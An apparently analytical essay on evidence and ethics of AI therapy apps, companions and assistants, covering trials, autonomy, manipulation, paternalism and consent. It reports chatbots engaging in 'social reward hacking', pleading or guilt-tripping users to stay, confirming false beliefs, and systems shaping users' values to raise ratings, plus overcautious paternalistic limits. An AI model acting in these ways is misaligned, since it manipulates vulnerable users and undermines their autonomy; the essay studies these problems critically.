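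Comparing a therapy app with a general chatbot is a stricter test than comparing it with no treatment. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT or to no treatment for three weeks. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbots beat no treatment, ChatMind by 0.47 and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on a second depression questionnaire, on anxiety or on wellbeing, and ChatMind didn't significantly beat ChatGPT on any measure. The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for the therapy app. Still, a company needs a comparison like this one to credit its results to its therapeutic design, and the Therabot and Flourish trials didn't include one.

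It is also unclear how long the benefits last. In the trials that Gong and colleagues could follow up, mostly one to three months later, the effect on depression was 0.32 and the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes an older meta-analysis of 32 trials that found short-term benefits of about 0.3 for depression, anxiety and wellbeing. According to *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), which seems to discuss the same analysis, the long-term effects were not significant and most of the trials did not follow participants beyond eight weeks. The benefits may fade, or the trials may have been too few and too short to detect lasting ones.

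### Advice from general assistants

Far more people discuss their troubles with a general assistant than with a therapy app. The largest trial of how this affects them comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group discussed hobbies and interests.

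Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. GPT-4o also offered suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. When the model had personal details about the user, the share who followed its advice on a problem rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. People weren't noticeably more cautious when more was at stake, and over 60% followed even the most consequential advice. Religious believers were more likely to follow it, though the trial doesn't show why.

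The advice did not detectably improve wellbeing more than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who had followed the advice were doing better than those who hadn't, but this was just as true of people who had followed advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.

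Both groups talked to the same model for the same length of time, so the novelty of the conversation and the pleasure of being listened to should have affected both. The comparison therefore isolates the value of discussing a problem. But everyone in the trial used AI, so there would also have been no difference between the groups if both kinds of conversation had helped equally. Luettgau and colleagues report that wellbeing had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up, which makes a large shared benefit unlikely. It would also be surprising if a 20-minute conversation with anyone affected answers to a general wellbeing questionnaire three weeks later. The trial is therefore better evidence that people act on AI advice than that the advice doesn't help them.

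The study found little sign of harm. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people got markedly worse on short measures of depression or anxiety, so discussing a problem didn't raise the risk. But the researchers used a filter to catch harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 people, or about 1%, would have received at least one.

The trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested repeated use. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked for OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They split participants into nine groups by format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

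Over the month, people became very slightly less lonely on average and also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The differences between groups were also small. People who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. However, having a voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text), and adjusting for time spent when the voice itself changed it can distort the result.

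More worryingly, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. They also reported more compulsive use. The advantages of voice faded at high levels of use. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose friend moves away in the second week may get lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for their answers from the first week can't account for that. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, a trial would have to pick people at random and either limit how long they can talk or encourage them to talk for longer.

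Random assignment has its own drawback, because it gives chatbots to people who may not want them. The title of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests that people who choose AI for themselves may benefit more from it. A widow who can't face another conversation with her family might benefit from a chatbot that doesn't help the average participant.

### Companions, after an hour and after a year

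The most favourable evidence on AI companions concerns how people feel soon after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, describes a two-week trial there with a different result. The trial assigned 296 first-term students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

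These findings are compatible. Ruo-Ning Li, the trial's lead author, told the news site 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after they have talked to a chatbot. A conversation can make someone's evening better without changing how lonely they are by the end of the month. The trial also gave the human partner an advantage, since a fellow student can become someone to have lunch with. That advantage fairly reflects what people can offer each other, but the widow may have nobody like that to text at two in the morning. The comparison with the journal is more relevant to her, and its result is not encouraging.

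The trial fits with Kirk and colleagues' finding of no benefit to mental health or social ties after four weeks, and with the null result in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Flourish seemed to reduce loneliness over several weeks, but it was compared only with a waiting list. Its makers suspect the reduction was partly because the app encourages users to do things with other people.

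Studies that last a year have to observe people rather than assign them to a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The researchers multiply these two associations, −0.17 and roughly 0.14, to estimate the indirect effect. By this route, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

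Even this tiny figure may not be due to the chatbot. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all at the second survey, so people whose social lives had collapsed for other reasons would produce the same pattern. Also, nearly two thirds of the original group had dropped out, and they may have fared differently.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to examine whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became more isolated. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk compared chatbots to "social junk food" in an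 interview with 404 Media, but he cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could drive both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

A study from Finland shows how hard it is to separate the effects of an AI companion from the distress that led people to use it. Researchers found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts by Replika users than in posts by similar groups, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. Aalto calls this one of the first causal studies of long-term effects. But the researchers also interviewed 18 users, who often said they had turned to an AI during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. A recently widowed woman who downloads Replika is likely to write sadder posts than someone who doesn't, even if the app helps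 her.

I think the year-long studies justify concern about people who use companions heavily, but they don't show that companions make the typical user lonelier. They are also poor evidence that companions are safe, because serious harm to a few people and modest help to many could average out to almost zero.

### What a product can promise

A company can fairly claim the results its own trial measured, for the kind of people it tested and the length of time it followed them. Therabot's makers can say that adults with certain disorders improved more over eight weeks than people on a waiting list, while staff monitored the conversations. They can't say that Therabot cut depression by 51%, because part of that drop might have happened without it. Flourish can claim that its users felt somewhat more positive after six weeks, but not that it treats or prevents depression. The maker of an AI companion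 can tell lonely users that a conversation may make them feel better that day, but it has no good basis for promising that they will be less lonely a year later.

The evidence of benefit is weakest for general assistants, even though people readily follow their suggestions. No trial here shows that taking an assistant's personal advice improves people's lives. Luettgau and colleagues' trial found low rates of harm, but this doesn't show that such advice is safe for everyone, because the trial used a filter, involved a single short conversation and lacked people in crisis.

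Any claim of benefit also applies only to the version that researchers tested. The trials by Luettgau, Fang and Kuta and their colleagues used GPT-4o, a model first released in May 2024, and 16 of the 29 trials that Gong and colleagues pooled used chatbots that follow scripts. A newer model may be better at supporting people or at keeping them talking. If a company replaces the model behind its app, users can no longer learn much about the app from its old trial.

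## When does helping someone feel better interfere with their autonomy?

A chatbot could wrong people even if it reliably made them feel better. If a woman slipped an antidepressant into her widowed sister's tea, the widow might cheer up and still have good reason to object, because her sister had changed her mood without asking. Philosophers usually explain this objection in terms of autonomy, but they disagree about what autonomy requires.

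### Whose desires are they?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an autonomous person as someone who acts competently and on desires that are in some sense her own. Competence includes rational thought and self-control, and most adults have enough of both. A grieving widow who sleeps badly can still run her own life. But someone who is autonomous in general can lack autonomy in one area, like a smoker who can't quit. The widow's nightly conversations with an AI system could therefore interfere with her autonomy even if nobody doubts her competence.

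It is harder to say what makes a desire her own. Harry Frankfurt gave the most influential answer, which starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. On his account, a desire is a person's own when she wants it to be the one she acts on. The widow's desire to write to the chatbot at night is her own if she is content to be someone who does that. But if she shuts her phone in a drawer, takes it out ten minutes later and wishes she didn't want to, she is acting against her will. This explains why emotional dependence can threaten autonomy even when the conversations are pleasant.

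The chatbot may also have shaped the user's approval of her habit of talking to it. If it has told her for months that their talks are the healthiest part of her day, her contentment with the habit is as suspect as the habit itself. Asking whether she approves of her own approval doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbot may have shaped that judgment too.

John Christman looks instead at how she came to have the desire. Roughly, it is hers if she would not have resisted the process that produced it, had she been paying attention. Suppose someone tells the widow that the chatbot learned its manner from raters who liked warm replies, and that its goodnights tend to keep people talking. The desire passes Christman's test if she doesn't mind this and fails if she is appalled. The process has affected the mind she judges it with, so the objection to Frankfurt's test still partly applies.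 But Christman's test is more useful to a developer because it helps identify what users would need to know. In their essay on human-AI relationships, Kirk and colleagues similarly call for systems that help people notice patterns in their dealings with an AI that they would reject on reflection.

Frankfurt and Christman both allow an autonomous person to want almost anything. Reath (1998) explains in *Autonomy, ethical* that other philosophers also require her to be able to correct her values by objective standards. They might deny that anyone could autonomously give up human company for a chatbot. This view risks counting people as autonomous only if they live in ways the philosopher approves of. Reath points out in *Normative dimensions of autonomy* that autonomous people can take on ties that bind them, so attachment alone does not make someone less autonomous, even a woman who would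 be lost without her sister.

These disagreements make autonomy hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides it into authenticity, agency and competence, but acknowledges that researchers haven't agreed how to define it for interactions between people and AI. The report cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about a million people, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of them would want to be free of the attachment.

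### When influence becomes manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe online manipulation as using technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. They consider the damage to autonomy a deeper harm than the money it can cost people. Their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with journalists' discovery that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless".

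The definition works well for some of the ways a chatbot might treat the widow. An app might infer from her messages that she is loneliest on Sunday evenings. If it offers her a subscription then without telling her why, it manipulates her. If it instead tells her that Sundays seem hard for her and asks whether she would like a message then, she can see what it is doing and say no.

Some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden, because guilt-tripping is a standard example of manipulation and people often do it openly. A chatbot that tells a user it will be lonely without her is making a similarly open plea. On one alternative account, a manipulator is careless about whether his influence helps the other person see good reasons for what she does.

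Carelessness is also easier to apply to a machine than "targeting", which implies intent. A chatbot's pleading may be an unplanned by-product of its training. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of by-product "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way that defeats its designers' purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. In social reward hacking, an AI uses emotional cues to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against a swindler.

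An AI system can comfort someone without giving them reasons and still respect their autonomy. Suggesting that a widow breathe slowly calms her without offering any argument, but she knows what the suggestion is for and can ignore it, so her judgement stays intact. A program that pleads with her by pretending to be lonely does interfere with her judgement.

### When the wishes themselves change

An AI can also change what someone wants gradually and openly, so that she endorses her wishes at every stage. Suppose the widow has one free evening a week. In January, she values an evening with friends at 5 and an evening with the AI at 3. But the AI is easy company and always suggests another chat, so she spends every free evening with it. After six months, she values an evening with friends at 2 and one with the AI at 6. If the AI had encouraged her to go out instead, she would have spent all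 52 free evenings that year with friends, and her values would have stayed the same.

| Values used to score the year | 52 evenings with the AI | 52 evenings with friends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her values in January | 52 × 3 = 156 | 52 × 5 = 260 |
| Her values in July | 52 × 6 = 312 | 52 × 2 = 104 |

The AI's policy of inviting her back has left her 104 points worse off by her January values and 208 points better off by her July values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by every set of values the person might come to have.

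One compromise is to score each evening by the values she holds at the time, but the result then depends on how long we count. Over the first year, the AI's total is 26 × 3 + 26 × 6 = 234, less than the 260 from evenings with friends. The AI falls behind by 2 points a week for the first six months and then gains 1 point a week, so it draws level after 18 months and is ahead from then on.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple model in which a person can change from one set of values to another but not back. A system that maximises satisfaction as it occurs, and plans far enough ahead, will change the person if she would then be more satisfied on average than she could ever be unchanged. Their example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points at first for showing him one, but once he has become a believer, he awards it 100 points every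 time.

They compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table applies them to the widow, on the assumption that her values would have stayed the same without the AI.

| Values the system serves | What it favours here | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those she has at each moment | Friends over one year, the AI beyond 18 months | Rewards the system for changing her |
| Those she ends up with | The AI | Gives her earlier wishes no weight |
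| Those she began with | Friends | Holds her to wishes she may outgrow |
| Those she would have had without the system | Friends | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
| Those she has at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | Friends | May leave the system nothing to do |
| Those she has at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Friends | Ignores harm that comes later |
| One set that a designer picks as correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to pick |
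| Every set she might come to have | Friends | Often rules out everything but inaction |

According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual method of training on human ratings comes close to serving the values a person ends up with, because raters judge a reply after it has influenced them. A therapy chatbot built instead to serve the values its user started with would encourage any unhealthy thinking the user brought to the first session, even though this approach sounds safer.

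The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a system to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as not having the system. This forbids the AI to replace the widow's friends, because her January self would be worse off. But suppose her friends can see her only every other week, and she values an evening alone at 1 in both January and July. The AI's company on those evenings is worth more than that to both versions of her, 3 to one and 6 to the other, so it may keep her company when her friends can't, as long as she goes on seeing them.

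The proposal, though attractive, assumes that designers know what every version of her would think and what she would have done without the system. It also gives a veto to any version the system could bring about, including one nobody would trust, such as Bob the conspiracy theorist. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

We also can't tell from the numbers which changes are legitimate. If the friends were drinking companions and the AI were an evening class, the same numbers would mean a recovery, and most people would approve of it. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, and conclude that designers must either do only what is unambiguously good, which may be very little, or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often find acceptable ways to help friends whose wishes are changing, without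 a theory of how to weigh the old wishes against the new.

Designers can't make that judgement from satisfaction scores. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that these scores don't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. The widow's change is much larger than any in the trials, though, where a month with a warm chatbot only modestly increased people's wish for AI company.

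### Three dilemmas within one person

Engineers use "alignment" to mean making an AI act on human goals. Kirk and colleagues propose "socioaffective alignment", which also accounts for how a person and an AI change each other over a long relationship. They describe three dilemmas, all of which the widow could face.

One conflict is between what a widow wants now and what will help her later. The chatbot can soothe her tonight or help her relearn how to get through an evening alone. Kirk and colleagues suggest that some systems should include friction, small obstacles that keep people from losing their abilities. If her husband always wrote the family letters, for example, the chatbot might ask her to draft one before it helps.

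Another dilemma is that the chatbot's guidance becomes more useful as it gets to know her, but it also becomes harder to tell whether her choices are her own, because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. The remaining dilemma is that the chatbot may ease her loneliness, but someone who gets used to a companion that never objects may lose patience with people who do, such as a sister.

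Kirk and colleagues link these dilemmas to the three needs in self-determination theory. These needs give a designer more guidance than a satisfaction score does, but they don't settle how much discomfort tonight is worth accepting for a given amount of recovery next year. A designer who uses them also takes a side in the dispute about wellbeing, because if relatedness is a basic need, the widow is missing something when she withdraws from other people, whether or not she agrees.

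### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to count conversations that put autonomy at risk. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and rated three kinds of "disempowerment potential" in them as none, mild, moderate or severe.

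A conversation can distort someone's view of reality by leaving them with false beliefs, for instance if the chatbot agrees with the widow's suspicion that her in-laws are plotting over the will. It can distort her value judgements if she lets the AI make moral judgements for her and it says, for example, that her brother-in-law is toxic and she owes him nothing. It can distort her actions if the AI takes over decisions that express her values, such as by writing the message that cuts him off, which she then sends word for word.

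Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment, which can exist without harm, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what someone really valued or did next. They compare the AI to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what she understands about her own illness. Every appointment has some potential to disempower her, but it does so only if the doctor departs from what she considers her own best interests. If a widow keeps asking Claude whether she is in the right and gets firm verdicts, the conversation counts as having disempowerment potential even if she would have reached the same verdicts alone.

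Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The kinds involving value judgements and actions were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential was more common and depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject of the conversation | Moderate or severe potential of any kind |
| --- | --- |
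| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Under 1% |

When Claude distorted a user's view of reality, it was usually by emphatically giving the confirmation the user was looking for, which the user then built on. Claude seldom invented facts. In some severe cases, it affirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or were prophets. Making a model warmer may increase this risk. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs.

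The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% a user had done something that didn't reflect their values. The second group included people who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. Most of the users with false beliefs continued to hold them.

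Sharma and colleagues think these figures are too low, because someone who regrets taking the chatbot's advice may never come back to say so. Classification errors could also make the figures too high. When the true rate is around five in 10,000, a few false alarms in every 10,000 conversations would inflate it substantially. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale. The results give a rough idea of frequency and a more reliable comparison between subjects, and they apply only to Claude.

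The finding on approval matters most for how developers train these systems. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had taken on a false belief. Companies can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to detect advice that people regret, but not false beliefs that people are happy with.

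This doesn't prove that people prefer to lose control, because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have a robust wish to defer to someone else. Training also didn't seem to make disempowering replies much more common. The researchers used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts written to invite disempowering answers. The share of disempowering replies barely changed, so the reward model neither favoured them nor filtered them out.

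### The opposite danger

A developer who reads these findings might play it safe with a chatbot that reminds the widow to take breaks, answers "I miss him" with a helpline number, and ends the conversation after twenty minutes, but this could also override her own choices.

A time limit that a company imposes on a user for her own sake, without her consent, is paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that whoever interferes must do so only because they believe it will be good for her. If the company wants to save on computing costs or avoid a lawsuit, the limit is not paternalistic by this definition, though it feels the same to her.

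A reminder that she can dismiss is milder. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call such devices nudges and argue that they preserve freedom because they leave every option open. They add that no way of presenting choices is neutral, so a company can't escape responsibility by leaving reminders out. But they defend nudges towards goals that the person already has, so a company that reminds her to log off needs some evidence that she wants to.

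Dworkin's distinctions help show which interventions are easier to defend. A soft paternalist interferes only to find out whether someone is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In John Stuart Mill's example, we may stop a man who is about to step onto a damaged bridge if we can't warn him. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could ask the widow whether she is safe, or make sure she knows that it is a program, and then respect her answer. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop her even if she understood the risk.

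Dworkin also distinguishes interference with a person's means from interference with her ends. If the widow has said she wants to see more of her friends, a chatbot that brings up Thursday's invitation helps her do so. If she says she has finished with her friends and the chatbot keeps bringing them up, it is challenging her ends, which is much harder to justify. The example of her changing values complicates this distinction, because her ends in July differ from those in January, and an intervention that serves one set will frustrate the other.

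A company might reply that declining to offer a product doesn't interfere with anyone. Dworkin discusses a father who distrusts one child's way with money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear that the father has interfered with anyone's liberty. Similarly, a company that never offers romantic chatbots has taken nothing from the widow. This defence is weaker once she has come to rely on a companion. Kirk and colleagues report that users were heartbroken when companies changed what their companions were allowed to say about sex. The defence is weaker still if a company quietly makes her chatbot colder. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts both limits on a person's liberty and interference with her decision-making as paternalism. On that broader definition, a hidden change meant to loosen her attachment could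 be paternalistic even though she can still write to the chatbot whenever she likes.

Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who would interfere with a competent adult for her own good. That burden is hard to meet for a rule that covers every chatbot user, because the trials have found little effect, good or bad, on the average user's mental health. The widow may also have nowhere else to go for help, like some of Ash's former users in the UK. The burden is lighter when someone is in acute danger. Sharma and colleagues, who otherwise want AI to leave people in charge, say that immediate safety should come first in a crisis. The burden may also be lighter when a short-term limit protects a person's long-term ability to choose. Mill refused to let people sell themselves into slavery for this reason, but few chatbot habits threaten that ability nearly as much.

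### Whose idea of wellbeing?

Suppose the widow tells the chatbot that she would rather spend Christmas Day talking to it than go to her sister's. A system that defers to her accepts this and asks what she would like to do that day. A system that promotes things most people agree are good, such as close relationships, urges her to go. A system that tries to help her clarify her own values asks what she dreads about the visit and whether she would be glad afterwards that she stayed home.

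Deferring to the widow's wishes has the strongest claim to respecting her. Mill thought a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", and a company that has never met her is poorly placed to know better. But deference gives no guidance when her earlier and later wishes conflict, and a company can exploit it by shaping her wishes and then deferring to them.

Appealing to agreed goods partly protects her from this. A system that treats friendship as valuable in its own right won't count her loss of interest in her friends as a success. The system can also draw on evidence about what usually helps people, which she may not have. But people agree on such goods only in general terms. Most would include friendship, but they disagree about how much of it a person needs and what it may be given up for. A hermit has reasons for choosing solitude that a checklist of human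 needs would leave out, and the widow may just want to spend one Christmas quietly.

Sharma and colleagues favour helping people clarify their values. They argue that developers should not train AI to embody a fixed set of good values, because each person has to discover her own. An AI that substitutes its judgement for hers risks disempowering her, even when it is meant to help. They draw on Carl Rogers, a psychotherapist who tried to restore his clients' ability to sense what mattered to them and act on it. This approach can still work when someone's values change, since the system can remind the widow of what she said in January and ask what she thinks of it now.

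Asking people to consult their own values is less neutral than it seems. Many religious people believe that their values come from God or a tradition, and that looking inward is likely to lead them astray. Questions can also steer people. "What do you dread about the visit?" assumes that the person dreads it. Someone who asks for comfort at two in the morning may not want to examine her values. The approach can also be reduced to a stock phrase. Sharma and colleagues found that the model they used to grade replies sometimes judged identical advice differently just because one reply added something like "but you know best".

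The three approaches suit different moments. On most nights little is at stake, and the chatbot can give the widow the comfort she asks for. Agreed goods are more useful for deciding when to ask a question than for deciding the answer. If she plans to spend Christmas without her family, the chatbot has a reason to ask about it, because the plan could affect relationships she will want later. It should ask once and be open to either answer. If she has thought about it and still wants to stay at home, the chatbot would be steering her again if it kept raising the subject.

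## Can a person consent to being changed by an AI?

If the widow had knowingly agreed to let a chatbot steer her, much of the case against steering her would no longer apply. Consent can make it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong a person, which is why surgeons may cut into patients who have agreed to an operation. It is less clear that ticking a box can make it permissible for a chatbot to steer someone over six months of conversation.

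The fullest account of consent comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a patient must receive the relevant facts (disclosure), grasp them (understanding), agree freely (voluntariness) and be capable of making the decision (capacity). Participants in medical research also have a right to withdraw at any point.

### Signing up for a companion app

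Suppose the widow downloads a companion app and accepts its terms. Courts have used three standards to decide what a doctor should tell a patient, and each would require the app's company to tell her different things. Under the professional standard, the company need only mention what companies in its field usually mention, which may be very little. Under the reasonable-person standard, it would have to disclose whatever a reasonable person would find relevant, such as the fact that the companion may try to stop her leaving. Under the individual standard, it would have to disclose whatever matters to her in particular, which for a new widow might include whether the companion will say that it misses her.

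Some popular apps would struggle to meet the last two standards. In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat (2025) points out that users of Character.AI rarely know who created a character, what shaped its emotional manner or which moderation rules apply to it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five widely used companion apps and found substantial dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make.

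Full disclosure wouldn't guarantee understanding. Many volunteers in medical trials don't realize that a trial is meant to gather knowledge and may do nothing for their own health. The widow could similarly assume that her AI companion asks after her every night purely for her benefit, even if its maker earns more the longer she talks.

Her agreement might also seem involuntary if she has nobody else to talk to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some philosophers think he can't consent freely because he has no decent alternative. But neither does a rich patient whose only hope is a very unpleasant drug, and nobody thinks her doctor should withhold it. A better test is whether the offer itself unfairly reduces the person's options. Offering a lonely woman a companion gives her one more option. The company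 starts to take options away if the companion discourages her from seeing friends, or if the company waits until she is attached and then charges her to keep everything she has told the companion about her husband.

Withdrawing consent can be hard, even though anyone can delete an app in seconds. When Bhat surveyed 344 Character.AI users in January 2025, several mentioned the warning, shown when someone tries to delete an account, that they would lose "the love that we shared". One person wrote, "I deleted the app three times... I keep reinstalling it." Another felt guilty about leaving, as if abandoning someone.

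Bhat's survey shows that some people who want to stop using the product find it hard, and that the product made it harder. Bhat classified 77% of respondents as describing a loss of control over their use, but this figure can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because Bhat recruited on two Reddit forums, one of them for people trying to quit, and coded the answers without a second coder.

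### Does agreeing at the start cover what comes later?

A company could fix its sign-up screen and still face a deeper objection, which runs as follows:

1. Consent to an influence is valid only if the person grasps its likely effects.
2. A long relationship with an AI changes people gradually, in ways that researchers know little about, so nobody can grasp the effects at sign-up.
3. Talking to an AI makes people more willing to go on talking to it, so their decision to stay can't supply the consent that was missing at the start.

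If all of this is right, a company can't treat either the widow's signature or her continued use as permission to change her.

Requiring a person to grasp the likely effects is probably too strict. Millum and Bromwich argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that a person needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. In one of their examples, Ezra agrees to have sex for the first time and finds it disappointing. He couldn't have known what it would be like, but his consent was valid because he and his partner shared an understanding of what they were about to do. By the same reasoning, the widow can consent to nightly conversations without foreseeing how she will feel about them in July.

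This account permits companies less than it seems to, because consent covers only what both sides understand the proposal to mean. If a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood and he thinks she means to sketch it, his "yes" doesn't permit her to use a needle. A woman who signs up for a "supportive friend" has not agreed to one that pleads with her when she says goodnight, unless she knew that this was part of the offer. Most conversation needs no special permission, but anything that would otherwise wrong her does, such as pressure or the sale of her secrets.

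In medicine, patients can validly consent to take an experimental drug even though nobody yet knows all its side effects. Some philosophers add that a person can validly consent to something she can't fully understand, as long as she knows this and still prefers to go ahead. On this view, a widow could consent to using an app after reading "we don't know how a year of daily use will affect you", but not if its maker had tested for emotional dependence and kept the results to itself.

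### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, has described a kind of ignorance that disclosure can't remove. In her best-known example, Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say they love it, but you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and by then you will care about different things. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes what you care about most deeply. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

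In L. A. Paul's thought experiment, people who have become vampires recommend it, but their testimony is suspect because the bite may have altered their desires. Similarly, happy users of an AI companion who say they wouldn't go back to life without it may have found something good, or the companion may have changed what they count as good. Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that even randomised experiments can't fully resolve this, because a treatment that radically changes people leaves the treated and untreated groups mismatched in a way the data don't reveal.

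In *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023) conclude that informed consent works poorly for choices about transformative experiences, especially where one side has more power and expertise. The same worry applies to AI companies, which know far more about their products than new users do.

For most people, though, using an AI companion is nothing like being bitten by Dracula. The trials lasted about a month and mostly found small changes, whereas Paul is concerned with changes that are effectively irreversible. The widow can also try the app for a week. She already knows what it is like to confide in someone, and perhaps to be unable to stop using something. Paul's critics similarly argue that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows a good deal about parenthood.

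The exceptions are relationships that become a large part of someone's life. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes AI companions that replace a human partner and others that supplement one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives love and religious conversion as examples, and notes that love can change people gradually. One coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance doesn't change a person's life, but after decades together she may want things she could not have imagined wanting. Gradual change gives her many chances to stop, but on any given evening there seems to be no need to decide.

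A trial week with an AI companion can also mislead, because the user may see only the undemanding part. According to *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), people in romantic relationships with AI first found it a "safe harbor" that required little of them. Later it simulated jealousy, anger and insecurity, and they had to look after its feelings.

Statistics could fill some of the gap, since the widow could read how much a month with a warm chatbot increased the average person's wish for AI company. But the philosopher Sarah Moss points out that a person can apply an average to herself only if she can rule out being an exception. If half of mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, a woman who plans to refuse an epidural can't assume her own chance is half, because the figure for women like her might be far lower. The average for warm chatbots comes from volunteers who talked to one for a few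 minutes on weekdays. The widow has just lost her husband and writes every night, so she may know the average effect and still have little idea how it would affect her.

### Does talking to an AI make people want more of it?

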